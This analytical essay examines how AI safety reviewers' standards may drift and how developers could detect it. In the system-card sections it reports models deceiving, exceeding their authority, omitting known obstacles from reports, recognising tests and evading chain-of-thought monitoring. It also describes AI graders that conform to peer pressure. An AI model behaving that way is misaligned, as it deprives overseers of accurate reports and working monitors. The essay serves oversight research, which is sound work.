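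How much the safety-case rule raises the standard depends on how often reviewers reject safety cases. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has given no figures for how often Control Room has stopped a job. If reviewers have to approve many similar jobs, they may start signing each case because it resembles the last one, and exceptions could then become accepted under the new rule too.

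### The previous model as a yardstick

Seven weeks after the news about GPT-6.1, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz quotes its main findings in thezvi. Both models "performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations", but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another model reads its written reasoning for signs of trouble.

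Comparing a model with its predecessor makes some sense, because nobody knows what rate of misbehaviour is safe, but people have used the earlier model and can see what went wrong. The comparison is fairest when developers run both models on the same tests under the same conditions. OpenAI warns readers of the GPT-6 Astra card not to compare its results directly with scores from older cards, because the tests and graders change. When OpenAI updated some alignment tests in September, it published GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions.

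Even identical tests can be unfair if testers built them from the older model's failures. OpenAI explains in the same card that it designed one set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, so those models' lower scores were expected. Suppose two models are equally robust and each gives way to a random 10% of prompts. If testers keep only the prompts that defeated the first model, it will fail on every one, while the second will resist 90% of them. GPT-6 Astra also did better against attackers that OpenAI had not used to train it, so some of its improvement was probably real, but the gap on a set like this exaggerates that improvement.

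Comparing a new model with its predecessor shows that the new one is safe enough only if the predecessor was. On one test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round a warning or barrier in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. This is a large improvement, and these were mostly low-stakes situations without the usual outer safeguards. But Astra then becomes the standard for the next model, which OpenAI could accurately call "similar" if it also did this in about a fifth of runs.

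The yardstick has changed with each release:

| New model | Compared with | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | About level on harmful content but slightly easier to jailbreak, by thezvi's reading | Released |
| GPT-5.6 | GPT-5.5 | More inclined to go beyond what the user intended, as OpenAI reported | Released |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | About half as many serious misalignment flags, but harder to monitor | Released |
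| GPT-6.1 Astra | Its predecessor | More deceptive and more likely to exceed its authority | Shelved |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | Similar on most alignment tests, but more likely to omit obstacles | Released |

GPT-6 Astra had half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol had itself done worse than GPT-5.5 on a related test. If Sol had overstepped twice as often as GPT-5.5, halving the rate would only have brought it back to GPT-5.5's level. The comparisons don't show whether that happened, because they use different tests.

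A series of small declines can also escape notice. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3% of 1,000 test tasks and each successor is one percentage point worse. Any single step would usually be too small to distinguish from chance, so the developer could report each new model as similar to the last. After five steps the rate would be 8%, and a direct comparison with the first model would almost certainly reveal the difference. Drug regulators call the same problem biocreep. It can arise when a trial only has to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one, and each approved drug becomes the comparison for the next.

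The same score can also stand for more danger than before. Mowshowitz objects in thezvi that tests become more misleading and the challenges harder as models improve, so similar scores mean that OpenAI is losing ground. Recognising tests is one way this can happen. Suppose that a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share *a* of them. If it misbehaves in a share *q* of ordinary tasks, testers will measure

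m = (1 − a) × q

Suppose, hypothetically, that a model suppresses a behaviour whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises half of its tests and testers measure a rate of 2%, the rate in ordinary use is 4%. If its successor recognises three-quarters of its tests and also scores 2%, the rate in ordinary use is 8%. Nobody has shown that either Astra model behaves this way, but Transformer, an AI news site, raised the possibility about GPT-6 Astra in September, and OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2.

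Weaker monitoring has a similar effect. If a monitor misses 10% of one model's misbehaviour and 20% of its successor's, twice as much goes undetected even if both models misbehave at the same rate. GPT-6.2 Astra is also more capable. OpenAI says this is the first model it has released that is High in AI self-improvement, so a deceptive report about a research task could matter more than it would have a year earlier.

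OpenAI can answer that reviewers judge a model together with its safeguards, and that it applied its strongest safeguards yet to GPT-6.2. It describes its review in November as a check on whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. Better protection could justify releasing a model that behaves no better than the last, or even slightly worse. But showing that it does requires an estimate of the total risk, which the sentence about similar scores doesn't include.

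Comparing GPT-6.2 with GPT-6.1 is more revealing than comparing it with GPT-6. In September, reviewers held back GPT-6.1 partly because it misreported its work more than its predecessor did. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2, which was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from its reports. GPT-6.2's fault may have been much milder, and OpenAI may have fixed the problem of exceeding authority in between. The reviewers may also have become more tolerant. Results for all three models on the same honesty tests would help to show which explanation is right, especially if OpenAI also gave the score at which it would have refused to release a model.

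### When colleagues' opinions are the evidence

The overall risk rating in Anthropic's system cards rose from "very low" for Claude Opus 5 to "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. Reviewers who wanted to avoid awkward findings could have kept writing "very low", so the change suggests that Anthropic's staff would still report bad news. But the company released Opus 5.5 too, and the ratings don't show whether its staff would have accepted a "low" risk earlier. If they would once have refused such a model, the standard has fallen, even though they reported the higher risk honestly. A rating that Anthropic had named in advance as too high to release would help to show whether the standard has changed.

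Anthropic has also used its employees' opinions to judge whether a model had crossed the threshold for automating AI research. By early 2026, its models did so well on most of the automated tests that the tests could not rule this out, so for Claude Opus 4.6, in February, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April, one of 18 thought it already could, and four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on the tools. Anthropic wrote that it suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had for the previous model.

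People who use a model every day know things that a test can't capture, so asking them is reasonable. The results depend on how independent their answers are, and outsiders can't tell whether the respondents had already discussed the matter. These are colleagues who use the same tools, hear about the same successes and know what a positive answer would mean for the company. If the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, the number of independent answers that n answers are worth is

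n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3 between them, 16 people's answers carry about as much information as three independent answers. Even 16 independent answers would leave a good deal of doubt. If 17% of all staff believed that the model could replace a junior researcher, there would be a 5% chance that none of the 16 did.

The follow-up conversations are harder to assess. Suppose that 4 of 18 people believe the model qualifies, and that each person has a 20% chance of misreading the question and giving the wrong answer. On average, about six will say yes. If the company then talks only to those six and clears up the misreadings, about three will still say yes, which is closer to the true four than the first count was. A one-sided follow-up can therefore improve the result, although it always errs towards a lower number. It does harm if it also talks people out of views they sincerely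 hold. A respondent who hears that most colleagues answered no might change her mind for the same reasons as a drug committee member who votes late.

Peer effects in staff surveys could directly alter a threshold decision, though there is no public evidence that they have. Anthropic could check this fairly easily by publishing the answers from before and after any discussion, and by questioning those who said no as closely as those who said yes.

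### What outsiders cannot see

A company's decision may not reflect its reviewers' standard. The two OpenAI employees who wanted better monitoring seem to have had a strict standard, but executives overrode them. Lawyers or managers may have decided how to interpret the rule for GPT-5.3-Codex, and the safety staff may have disagreed. Strict leaders could also have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra against the advice of lenient reviewers. Jain's statement makes that unlikely, but spokespeople usually present a decision as one that everyone involved shared.

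The cases that become public are also a poor sample, because journalists and watchdogs look for failures and companies advertise their restraint. Ordinary reviews, in which someone asks for another week of testing and does or doesn't get it, rarely become public. Without a count of these reviews, nobody can say whether refusals at any developer have become rarer. OpenAI's rewrite of its framework will make later comparisons even harder.

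The record also provides more evidence for some explanations than for others. Release dates appear in emails and revised rules have publication dates, but a reviewer who says nothing because her colleagues seem relaxed leaves no document. Commercial pressure and open revision would therefore be better documented than peer effects even if all three were equally common.

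## How drift could be detected early

A developer has records that outsiders lack, so it could catch drift before a bad release exposed it. Because the models and tests change along with the reviewers, the developer needs to hold something constant and check whether the reviewers' judgments change. Examination boards and airports have done this for years, and nearly all the evidence on how well it works comes from them rather than from AI companies.

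### Old files, new verdicts

A reference case is a past or invented case, kept unchanged, that reviewers judge again at intervals. Suppose a developer keeps the files of 20 earlier reviews, including some refusals and many borderline approvals. A small group outside the review team removes the names, the dates and anything the company learned later, and records the verdict the rules called for. Every few weeks, the group slips one file into a reviewer's ordinary work. The evidence in the file hasn't changed, so a more lenient verdict can't be due to a safer model or a better test.

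English exam boards check their examiners' marking on a huge scale. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016) describes how senior examiners choose real answers and agree a "definitive" mark for each. The boards then mix these answers, called seed items, into each examiner's ordinary marking. About one item in 20 is a seed, and the examiner doesn't know which. If her mark is too far from the definitive one, the board may advise her, retrain her or stop her from marking.

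In physics, examiners matched the definitive mark on almost 95% of seed items in 2015, and the remaining marks were too harsh about as often as they were too generous. But most physics questions are short and fairly objective, and Rhead and colleagues found that exact agreement fell steeply for questions worth more marks. A safety review is closer to a long essay, so a developer would have to tolerate a good deal of ordinary disagreement between reviewers, which could make a small drift hard to detect.

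*Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, a study of practical exams for clinicians, shows why the fixed item matters. The study found no significant trend in the ordinary scores as the exams went on. However, examiners also scored filmed performances, and they scored the same films 6.2% lower late in the sequence than early. Since the films had not changed, the examiners must have become stricter, which the ordinary scores had not revealed.

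Airports use hidden test items too. Threat image projection adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, and compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners whose hit rate on the projected images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, so hidden items can predict how well people do the real job.

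It takes a lot of them, though. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences and the rest was chance. If a test of reliability r becomes k times as long, its new reliability is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With 20 items instead of 100, k is 0.2 and the reliability drops to about 0.32. If safety reviewers resembled screeners in this respect, a company could learn little from 20 reference cases about which member of a panel had slipped. It could learn more about the panel as a whole, because it could pool the members' answers.

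### How reference cases fail

Reviewers may recognise past cases that are reused as tests. At the airport, the screeners' average hit rate rose above 90% over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had learned the images. With most screeners scoring near the top, their scores differed little, and the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 doubled from 93 to 189. A safety team handles few big cases and remembers them well. An OpenAI reviewer would surely recognise Astra's file even without its name, so a developer would need invented variants with different test scores and safeguards.

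A company can also choose the wrong mix of test cases. The airport recorded only whether screeners caught the projected threats, and had no usable figures on how often they stopped harmless bags. Its data therefore can't separate skill from readiness to raise an alarm, a distinction made in signal detection theory. A developer's set needs safe cases as well as unsafe ones, and most should be hard, because reviewers will still refuse an obviously dangerous model long after they have started approving doubtful ones.

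Old files also lose relevance as capabilities change. A file from 2024 might describe a model that could find simple flaws in software. A reviewer who approves it in 2026 because free tools now do the same may be right that the model adds little risk. The company could ask her to judge it as if it were still 2024, but people find it hard to ignore what they know. If the rules have changed since then, the company also has to tell her to apply the old ones, which reveals the test.

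The obvious remedy is to replace some files every year, as the airport did with at least 10% of its images. Outsiders, or former reviewers who left before the suspected change, would be better placed than the current panel to set the correct verdicts on the new files. If the current panel sets them and the company replaces a fifth of the set annually, then after five years the panel is measuring itself against its own recent verdicts. This is the same moving baseline as in the O-ring story.

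The meaning of "safe" may also change. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) argues that in discussions of AI, the word once concerned harm to health, property and the environment but now also covers systemic injustice, existential risk and milder harms to mental wellbeing. The evidence comes from published writing, not reviewers' decisions. If the argument is right, a reviewer might reject an old file over a harm that nobody once considered, even though the same reviewer has become more lenient about cyberattacks. An overall verdict would combine these two changes, so reviewers should judge each kind of harm separately.

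### What drifting examiners look like

Researchers on examinations call a change in how someone marks "rater drift". One common way to measure it is a Rasch model, which separates the quality of the work from the severity of the person marking it. In a simple version, for two neighbouring scores,

ln(odds of the higher score) = quality of the essay − severity of the rater − difficulty of that step

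A statistician can estimate whether a rater's severity changes from one day to the next, even though she marks different essays each day. Myford and Wolfe (2009) applied this approach to an American exam in English literature in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*. Some raters became more or less accurate as the marking went on, while others changed how they used the categories on the scale. A safety reviewer could drift in the second way if she began to write "approve with conditions" instead of "refuse" for the same kind of case, and this might not show up in a count of outright approvals.

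The method has limits even with plentiful data. In *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, Wolfe, Moulder and Myford tested it on simulated raters with built-in drift. It worked best when the changes were moderate or large. It had a better than even chance of detecting gradual practice and fatigue effects only when they were very large.

Groups of examiners seem steadier than their members. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) followed 1,329 raters who gave 644,670 scores to hidden answers that experts had already marked. The raters' collective accuracy did not change over time, but individuals' accuracy varied from day to day. The study measured accuracy as distance from the expert's score in either direction, so it could have missed a shift from too harsh to too lenient. *Marking consistency metrics an update* also found marking in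 England about as consistent in 2017 as in 2013. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) found that individual raters' severity was so unstable between 2002 and 2014 that it was difficult to predict from one exam to the next.

If people's standards drift independently, their errors largely cancel. Peer effects would be worrying because they make people drift in the same direction. The exam findings offer only limited reassurance, since examiners mostly mark alone, and in two of these studies they worked under constant monitoring. The findings suggest that a monitored standard can hold, but they are weak evidence about a panel that meets every week with nobody checking its work.

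### Second reviewers and private votes

In a blind second review, another reviewer judges the same live case without seeing the first verdict. Some exam boards do this with longer answers. Rhead and colleagues describe two ways to settle the result. In one, the candidate gets the higher of the two marks, unless they differ too much. In the other, the second examiner is senior and her mark stands. The higher-mark rule gives the benefit of the doubt to the candidate, but a safety review should presumably give it to the public by letting the stricter verdict stand until somebody resolves the difference.

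Comparing two reviewers' independent decisions on the same models shows how much they normally disagree and can reveal when one of them has drifted, but it can't detect drift they share. They may even agree more as their standards fall. Suppose 10 in every 100 models are unsafe, and each reviewer blocks 90% of unsafe models and 20% of safe ones. They will agree on 69% of models. If both slip to blocking 70% of unsafe models and 5% of safe ones, they will agree on 87%, because they now approve nearly all the safe models. A manager could easily attribute the higher agreement to better training.

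Shared drift would be less likely if the second reviewer came from another office, or from a group that did not work on the earlier cases. She also has to work from the test results rather than the first reviewer's summary, which may have left out the doubts.

Private votes take less work, because nobody does the review twice. Before the discussion, each panel member records a verdict and how far the case is from the point where her verdict would change. She cannot edit the entry later. Simultaneous voting reduced unanimity on the drug committees, but here the purpose is to measure drift. If members' private verdicts stay about as strict from year to year while the final decisions become more lenient, something in the meeting is causing the drift. If the private verdicts also become more lenient, either the cause is outside the meeting or members have absorbed the group's view and now apply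 it in their private verdicts.

Reviewers can still influence each other by talking before a private vote. They may also write cautiously if they think a manager or a court will read their entries, which would make them look stricter in private than they are.

### Logs of exceptions

An exception log is a dated list of every time somebody waives, shortens or delays a test, rewords a criterion, or decides that a rule doesn't apply. Each entry should name who requested the exception and who approved it, give the reason, and list any earlier exceptions they relied on. Each exception should also expire, so that someone has to argue for it again. Mulloy's six consecutive waivers for the shuttle's booster joint would have stood out in such a log, particularly since the reasons hardly changed.

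The log is the most direct test for normalization of deviance. It needs to include the total number of tests, because ten waived tests could be 20% of 50 or 2% of 500. For reworded criteria, the direction of the changes matters more than their number. If honest clarifications were equally likely to loosen or tighten a criterion, the chance of eight in a row loosening it would be 1 in 256.

Staff won't log a practice they no longer regard as an exception, and if the company rewrites the rule to match the practice, the count of exceptions falls to zero. The count may therefore rise and then drop when the lower standard becomes permanent. To catch this, an auditor would need to compare a sample of files with an old copy of the rules, whatever the log contains.

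### Adding up small changes

A drift of a few points per month won't stand out in any single month. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, to catch small lasting changes in factory output. It adds up small deviations and forgets them if they reverse. For a drift towards leniency,

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

where xₜ is how much more lenient than usual the latest reading is, in standard deviations, and k is an allowance for noise. The chart starts at zero and raises an alarm when S passes a limit h. Common choices are 0.5 for k and 4 for h.

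Suppose a panel privately re-judges a few old files each month, and staff compare its average severity with that of a baseline year. The readings below are invented.

| Month | x (positive means more lenient) | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 4.3 |

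The alarm comes in month 10, although every reading was within two standard deviations of normal. With these settings and independent readings, a steady panel would set off a false alarm about once every 336 months. A lasting change of one standard deviation would take about eight months to detect on average, and a change half that size would take about 27 months. A company worried about excessive strictness can run a second chart with the signs reversed.

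The chart measures drift only from its baseline, so if the panel's standards had already slipped in the baseline year, the lower standard counts as normal. The chart also fails if managers respond to every alarm by deciding that the new level is right and making it the baseline.

### Too few decisions

The harder problem is the amount of data. Suppose reviewers used to approve half of all borderline cases and now approve 70%. The number of independent judgements needed to detect this is

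n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real change. With 0.5 and 0.7, the answer is about 47. That assumes the company knows the old rate exactly. If it has to estimate the old rate as well, it needs about 93 judgements from each period. A rise from 50% to 60% would take 194 even with the old rate known.

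Peer effects make drift slower to detect, because correlated votes provide less information than independent ones. Suppose a company makes eight release decisions a year, four of them borderline, and ten reviewers vote on each. If the correlation between any two reviewers' votes is 0.3, the ten votes on a case provide less information than three independent votes would, and the company would need 18 borderline cases, or four and a half years, to detect drift. If reviewers simply copied one another, each case would count as a single vote and detection would take nearly 12 years.

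The company could detect drift sooner if reviewers recorded how far each case was from their cut-off instead of just a yes or no. If these margins followed a normal distribution, about 29 independent judgements would detect drift as reliably as 47 yes-or-no judgements. The company can also run as many reference cases as it has time for. A whole review may take days, so short extracts about a single question, such as whether a given safeguard is adequate, would be more practical than full files. Safety cases for individual research jobs would add live decisions, though reviewers could be lax about routine jobs and still strict about releases.

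### Matching signals to accounts

The competing accounts of drift should leave different traces in these records. None of the traces is conclusive alone.

| Signal | Best fit | What else could cause it | A useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers disagree less | Herding | Easier cases, or a standard so low that almost everything passes | Compare private votes with final ones |
| Accepted exceptions rise steadily and cite one another | Normalization of deviance | A badly written rule, or more careful logging | Ask an outsider to judge the latest exception against the original rule |
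| Separate teams shift at the same time | Common cause, such as a deadline | News that changes everyone's view of the risk | Re-judge old files once the deadline has passed |
| One team shifts soon after somebody joins or leaves | Threshold effect | The newcomer's own votes | Leave the newcomer's votes out |
| Verdicts change on the date of a new rule, and only on its subject | Open revision | A rule that caught up with existing practice | Apply the old rule to an old file |

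### Warning signs of a tipping point

Some systems show statistical symptoms before they tip. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues described them in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), mainly with ecosystems and the climate in mind. A system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances. If a fraction λ of each disturbance survives to the next reading, then

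variance of the readings = variance of the disturbances / (1 − λ²)

so as λ approaches 1, recovery slows and the readings vary more widely.

The threshold model has this property. In the bell-curve example, where the average personal threshold was 25%, a small disturbance near the strict resting point shrank to about a fifth of its size each round. If the average threshold fell to 22%, about three-fifths of the disturbance would remain after each round, and the variance would be about 50% larger. When the average falls to just above 21%, the strict resting point disappears and the whole organisation slides towards leniency. So in theory a warning appears after the average has fallen by only three percentage points.

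A developer could hardly use a change in λ as an early warning, because distinguishing a λ of one-fifth from a λ of three-fifths takes about 80 readings before the change and 80 after, or more than 13 years of monthly readings. The relaxed share in this example would also have risen only from just under 1% to just under 3%, so a panel of ten would usually have nobody in that group in either period.

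More data wouldn't solve every problem. A big enough deadline can push a team past its tipping point without a gradual approach, and readings can become more variable because the cases have become more varied. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed in 2012 that people who examine only systems that later collapsed will tend to find warning signs even when the collapse happened by chance.

A company could still check for slow recovery in a cruder way, by having reviewers re-judge a few old files just before a launch, just after it and a month later. If reviewers return to their earlier strictness within days after one launch, within weeks after the next, and not at all after the third, the company has good reason to investigate even without a formal test.

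### When a standard tightens unnoticed

Safety reviewers might become stricter, as the clinical examiners did. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found that people widen a category when examples of it become rare. As blue dots became scarcer in their experiments, participants began to call purple dots blue. In the experiment closest to safety review, participants played members of a research ethics board and judged 240 proposals. When clearly unethical proposals became less common, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Warning participants that blue dots would become rarer did not stop them from widening the category, and neither did telling them to be consistent and paying them for it.

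By this logic, if a company's models became much safer, its reviewers could keep finding about as many problems as before. They would block harmless models without noticing that their standard had changed, and managers under pressure to ship might then overcorrect.

Levari and colleagues also found the reverse effect. When they made blue dots more common, participants called fewer of the in-between dots blue. If each new AI model is more alarming than the last, reviewers might start calling only the worst ones unsafe. Their standard would then fall even without exceptions, deadline pressure or lenient colleagues. This finding comes from an experiment on dots, though, and nobody seems to have tested it on professional reviewers.

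Feedback on whether people were right also matters. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Participants who got no feedback then called more of the doubtful dots blue, as in the earlier study. Participants told after each dot whether they were right called fewer of them blue. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed, so the shift was in their cut-off for calling a dot blue. Lyu and colleagues suggest that feedback makes people notice their false alarms, which make up more of their mistakes when the target is rare, and try to reduce them.

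Safety reviewers will hear from a product team if they delay a harmless model, but they may never find out that they approved an unsafe one. This lopsided feedback would plausibly push them towards leniency. Reviewers could also learn to refuse less often from a company's reference cases, if unsafe files are rare and they hear the answer immediately after each one. The company might avoid this by delaying feedback and including a larger share of unsafe files, although a set full of dangerous models would distort reviewers' sense of what is normal.

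### Could a frozen AI grader be the yardstick?

Reviewers' standards can change over time, so a company can store one version of an AI model with fixed instructions and have it grade every case file for years. Staff would then track the gap between its grades and the reviewers' verdicts. If reviewers increasingly approve files that the model rates as risky, their standards may have slipped.

A fixed grader is useful mainly for kinds of evidence that existed when it was frozen. The training data of a model frozen in 2025 can't include attacks invented in 2027, so the gap between grader and reviewers could widen because the grader is out of date. It also reads only what staff put in the file. If teams start to describe the same results more reassuringly, the grader and the reviewers could both become more lenient and the gap would stay the same. Teams that can query the grader might learn what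 it rates highly. And if developers trained or selected it to match past approvals, it would reproduce any mistakes in those approvals.

Peer effects can also sway AI graders. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) told models acting as judges that 85% of people preferred one of two answers, and several models then tended to favour that answer. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) placed models in simulated groups whose other members answered wrongly, and the models often went along. Newer models may behave differently. Staff can keep a frozen grader from following colleagues' verdicts simply by removing earlier approvals and sign-offs from the file before it grades.

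Using several AI graders instead of one would add less independence than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that on one set of tests, two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. A frozen grader is therefore better for flagging possible drift than for deciding whether it has happened. When the gap between its ratings and those of the reviewers changes, people should read the relevant files to find out why.

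### What developers are known to do

Some published practices come close to these methods. OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face breach serves as a reference case for monitoring software, and its results for GPT-6 Astra on the updated alignment tests allow a fair comparison with later models. Both steps provide a fixed standard for judging models or monitors, but they don't show whether the people who interpret the results have changed their own standards.

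Anthropic's staff surveys on automated research resemble private votes, if respondents answered before discussing their answers with each other. Other staff also review its Risk Reports, but they work from the draft, so the review isn't blind. OpenAI could use Control Room to count refused and interrupted research jobs, though it has not published a count.

Anthropic produced the nearest thing to a public exception log in October 2024, when it revised its policy and admitted that it had not always met the letter of the previous version. Its examples included a set of evaluations it finished three days late. It judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk. That is believable, but the first in a long series of exceptions would also seem minor, so the list would be most useful when compared with later lists.

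These disclosures don't show whether any developer also has reviewers re-judge old cases in secret. A developer that did would have a good reason not to say which cases it used, but it could still publish how often its reviewers reached the original verdict.

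## How incentives differ between company reviewers and public regulators

A reviewer with good evidence and a clear rule may still favor approval or rejection because of the consequences she would personally face for a mistake. These consequences differ between an AI developer and a public agency, and a change in them can cause drift. Most of the evidence about regulators comes from drugs, patents and aircraft, while the evidence about AI developers is limited to a few disputed events from the second half of 2026.

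### A rule for the reviewer's own costs

Suppose a reviewer puts the chance that a product is harmful at p. Approving a harmful product would cost her H, in money, reputation or conscience, and blocking a safe one would cost her D. (H is a cost here, not the share of unsafe models that a panel blocks.) Approving has an expected cost of p × H and blocking has one of (1 − p) × D, so she does better by approving when

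p < D / (D + H)

If H is nine times D, she approves when the chance of harm is below 10%. If the two are equal, she approves when it is below 50%. This cut-off is her standard expressed as a probability, so a higher cut-off means a more lenient reviewer. Only the ratio of H to D matters, so if the company doubled both, her standard would not change. But if a launch became more valuable and only D doubled, her cut-off would rise from 10% to 18%.

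The effect of a penalty also depends on how likely it is to be applied. Suppose the penalty for a harmful approval would be 20 times as bad for a reviewer as the consequences of a needless refusal. If she were certain to be penalized for a harmful approval, it would be in her interest to refuse whenever the chance of harm was above about 5%. If investigators trace only one harmful approval in ten to the person who signed it, the expected penalty is only twice as bad for her as a needless refusal, and the cut-off rises to 33%.

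The rule optimistically assumes that she loses nothing by blocking a harmful product. Nobody finds out what a blocked AI model would have done, so colleagues may resent a correct refusal as much as a mistaken one. If she loses D with every refusal, she approves whenever p is below D/H. That threshold is 11% when H is nine times D, hardly different from before, but when H equals D she approves everything.

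The table compares the costs in the two settings, with the FDA as the regulator.

| | Staff at an AI developer | Reviewers at the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and equity | Often own shares in the company | Salaried, and generally barred from owning drug company shares |
| Promotion | Depends on managers who may also want the launch | Depends on the agency, though industry may offer a better-paid job |
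| Dismissal | Usually possible at short notice and without written reasons | After probation, requires written reasons and can be appealed |
| Deadlines | A launch date, which only an approval can meet | A review deadline, which a refusal also meets |
| Publicity | Customers complain about delays and strict safeguards | Injured patients make the news more often than patients who waited too long |
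| Legal liability | Falls mainly on the company | The law largely shields official judgements |

Owning shares in the company can make a reviewer more or less careful. Suppose she owns $2 million of shares, and would lose 1% of their value ($20,000) from a needless delay and 30% ($600,000) from a disaster. Her financial interest then favors delay when the probability of disaster is above about 3%. But if there is only a 5% chance that the disaster would become public before she sold, her expected loss from it falls to $30,000, and the threshold rises to 40%. Shares therefore make her careful about harm that would quickly lower the share price, and much less careful about harm that is slow, hard to trace or borne by other people.

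This matters more once a company's shares are easy to sell. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were aiming for share offerings that could break records. Anthropic's shares were trading by November. Neither company appears to have published how it pays its safety reviewers, or whether their bonuses depend on launches.

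Legal liability separates company reviewers from public regulators less than one might expect. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has called the liabilities that developers would face for harm from AI "incredible", according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are...*. Even if he is right, the company would pay most of them, so a reviewer there would be affected mainly through her shares and her job. An FDA reviewer would seldom face a personal claim.

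### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Balesni had been campaigning inside the company against model designs that would hide more of a model's reasoning from people. Wang had signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development.

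The three say they were given different reasons for being fired. In a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni has said that OpenAI accused him of "speaking too much to third-party safety organisations", as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports. Wang said the reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to her account in Financial Express, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT staff to remove it, later opened a sensitive message by mistake, and told the executive immediately.

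In an X post quoted by Scripps News, Balesni said he believed the three had been "fired for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". OpenAI denies this. On 9 October its research leaders wrote that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. They also wrote that the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, but did not say what the breach was.

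*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a later Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, traces the investigation to a 1 September story in The Information, a technology news site. The story claimed that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. To find the source, OpenAI's security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff suspected that Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, had passed on the information, and found that some of the researchers had exchanged disappearing messages with him on the app Signal.

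Greenblatt denies being the source, and all three deny sharing confidential information. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and he removed company secrets before sharing it. OpenAI told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said Wang's access to the mailbox was not itself the problem.

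Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that the stated reasons were probably a pretext, because they were weak and differed from person to person although OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings. This is some evidence of a pretext, but a genuine leak investigation could also find a different breach by each person and end on one day. The treatment of the other employees whom the security team questioned would be more informative. If some of them had used Signal in the same way, had never criticised the company's safety work and kept their jobs, Wiblin's suspicion would look much stronger. OpenAI has not published that comparison.

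The dismissals could change reviewers' incentives whichever side is right, because staff respond to what they think happened. If a reviewer with H at 9 and D at 1 now believes that objecting carries an extra 2% chance of losing a job she values at 100, her D rises to 3 and her cut-off rises from 10% to 25%. A company that dismisses staff for a real breach without explaining it can have this effect by accident, because colleagues can't tell which conduct to avoid. But they might conclude only that they should stay off Signal, and then D would hardly change.

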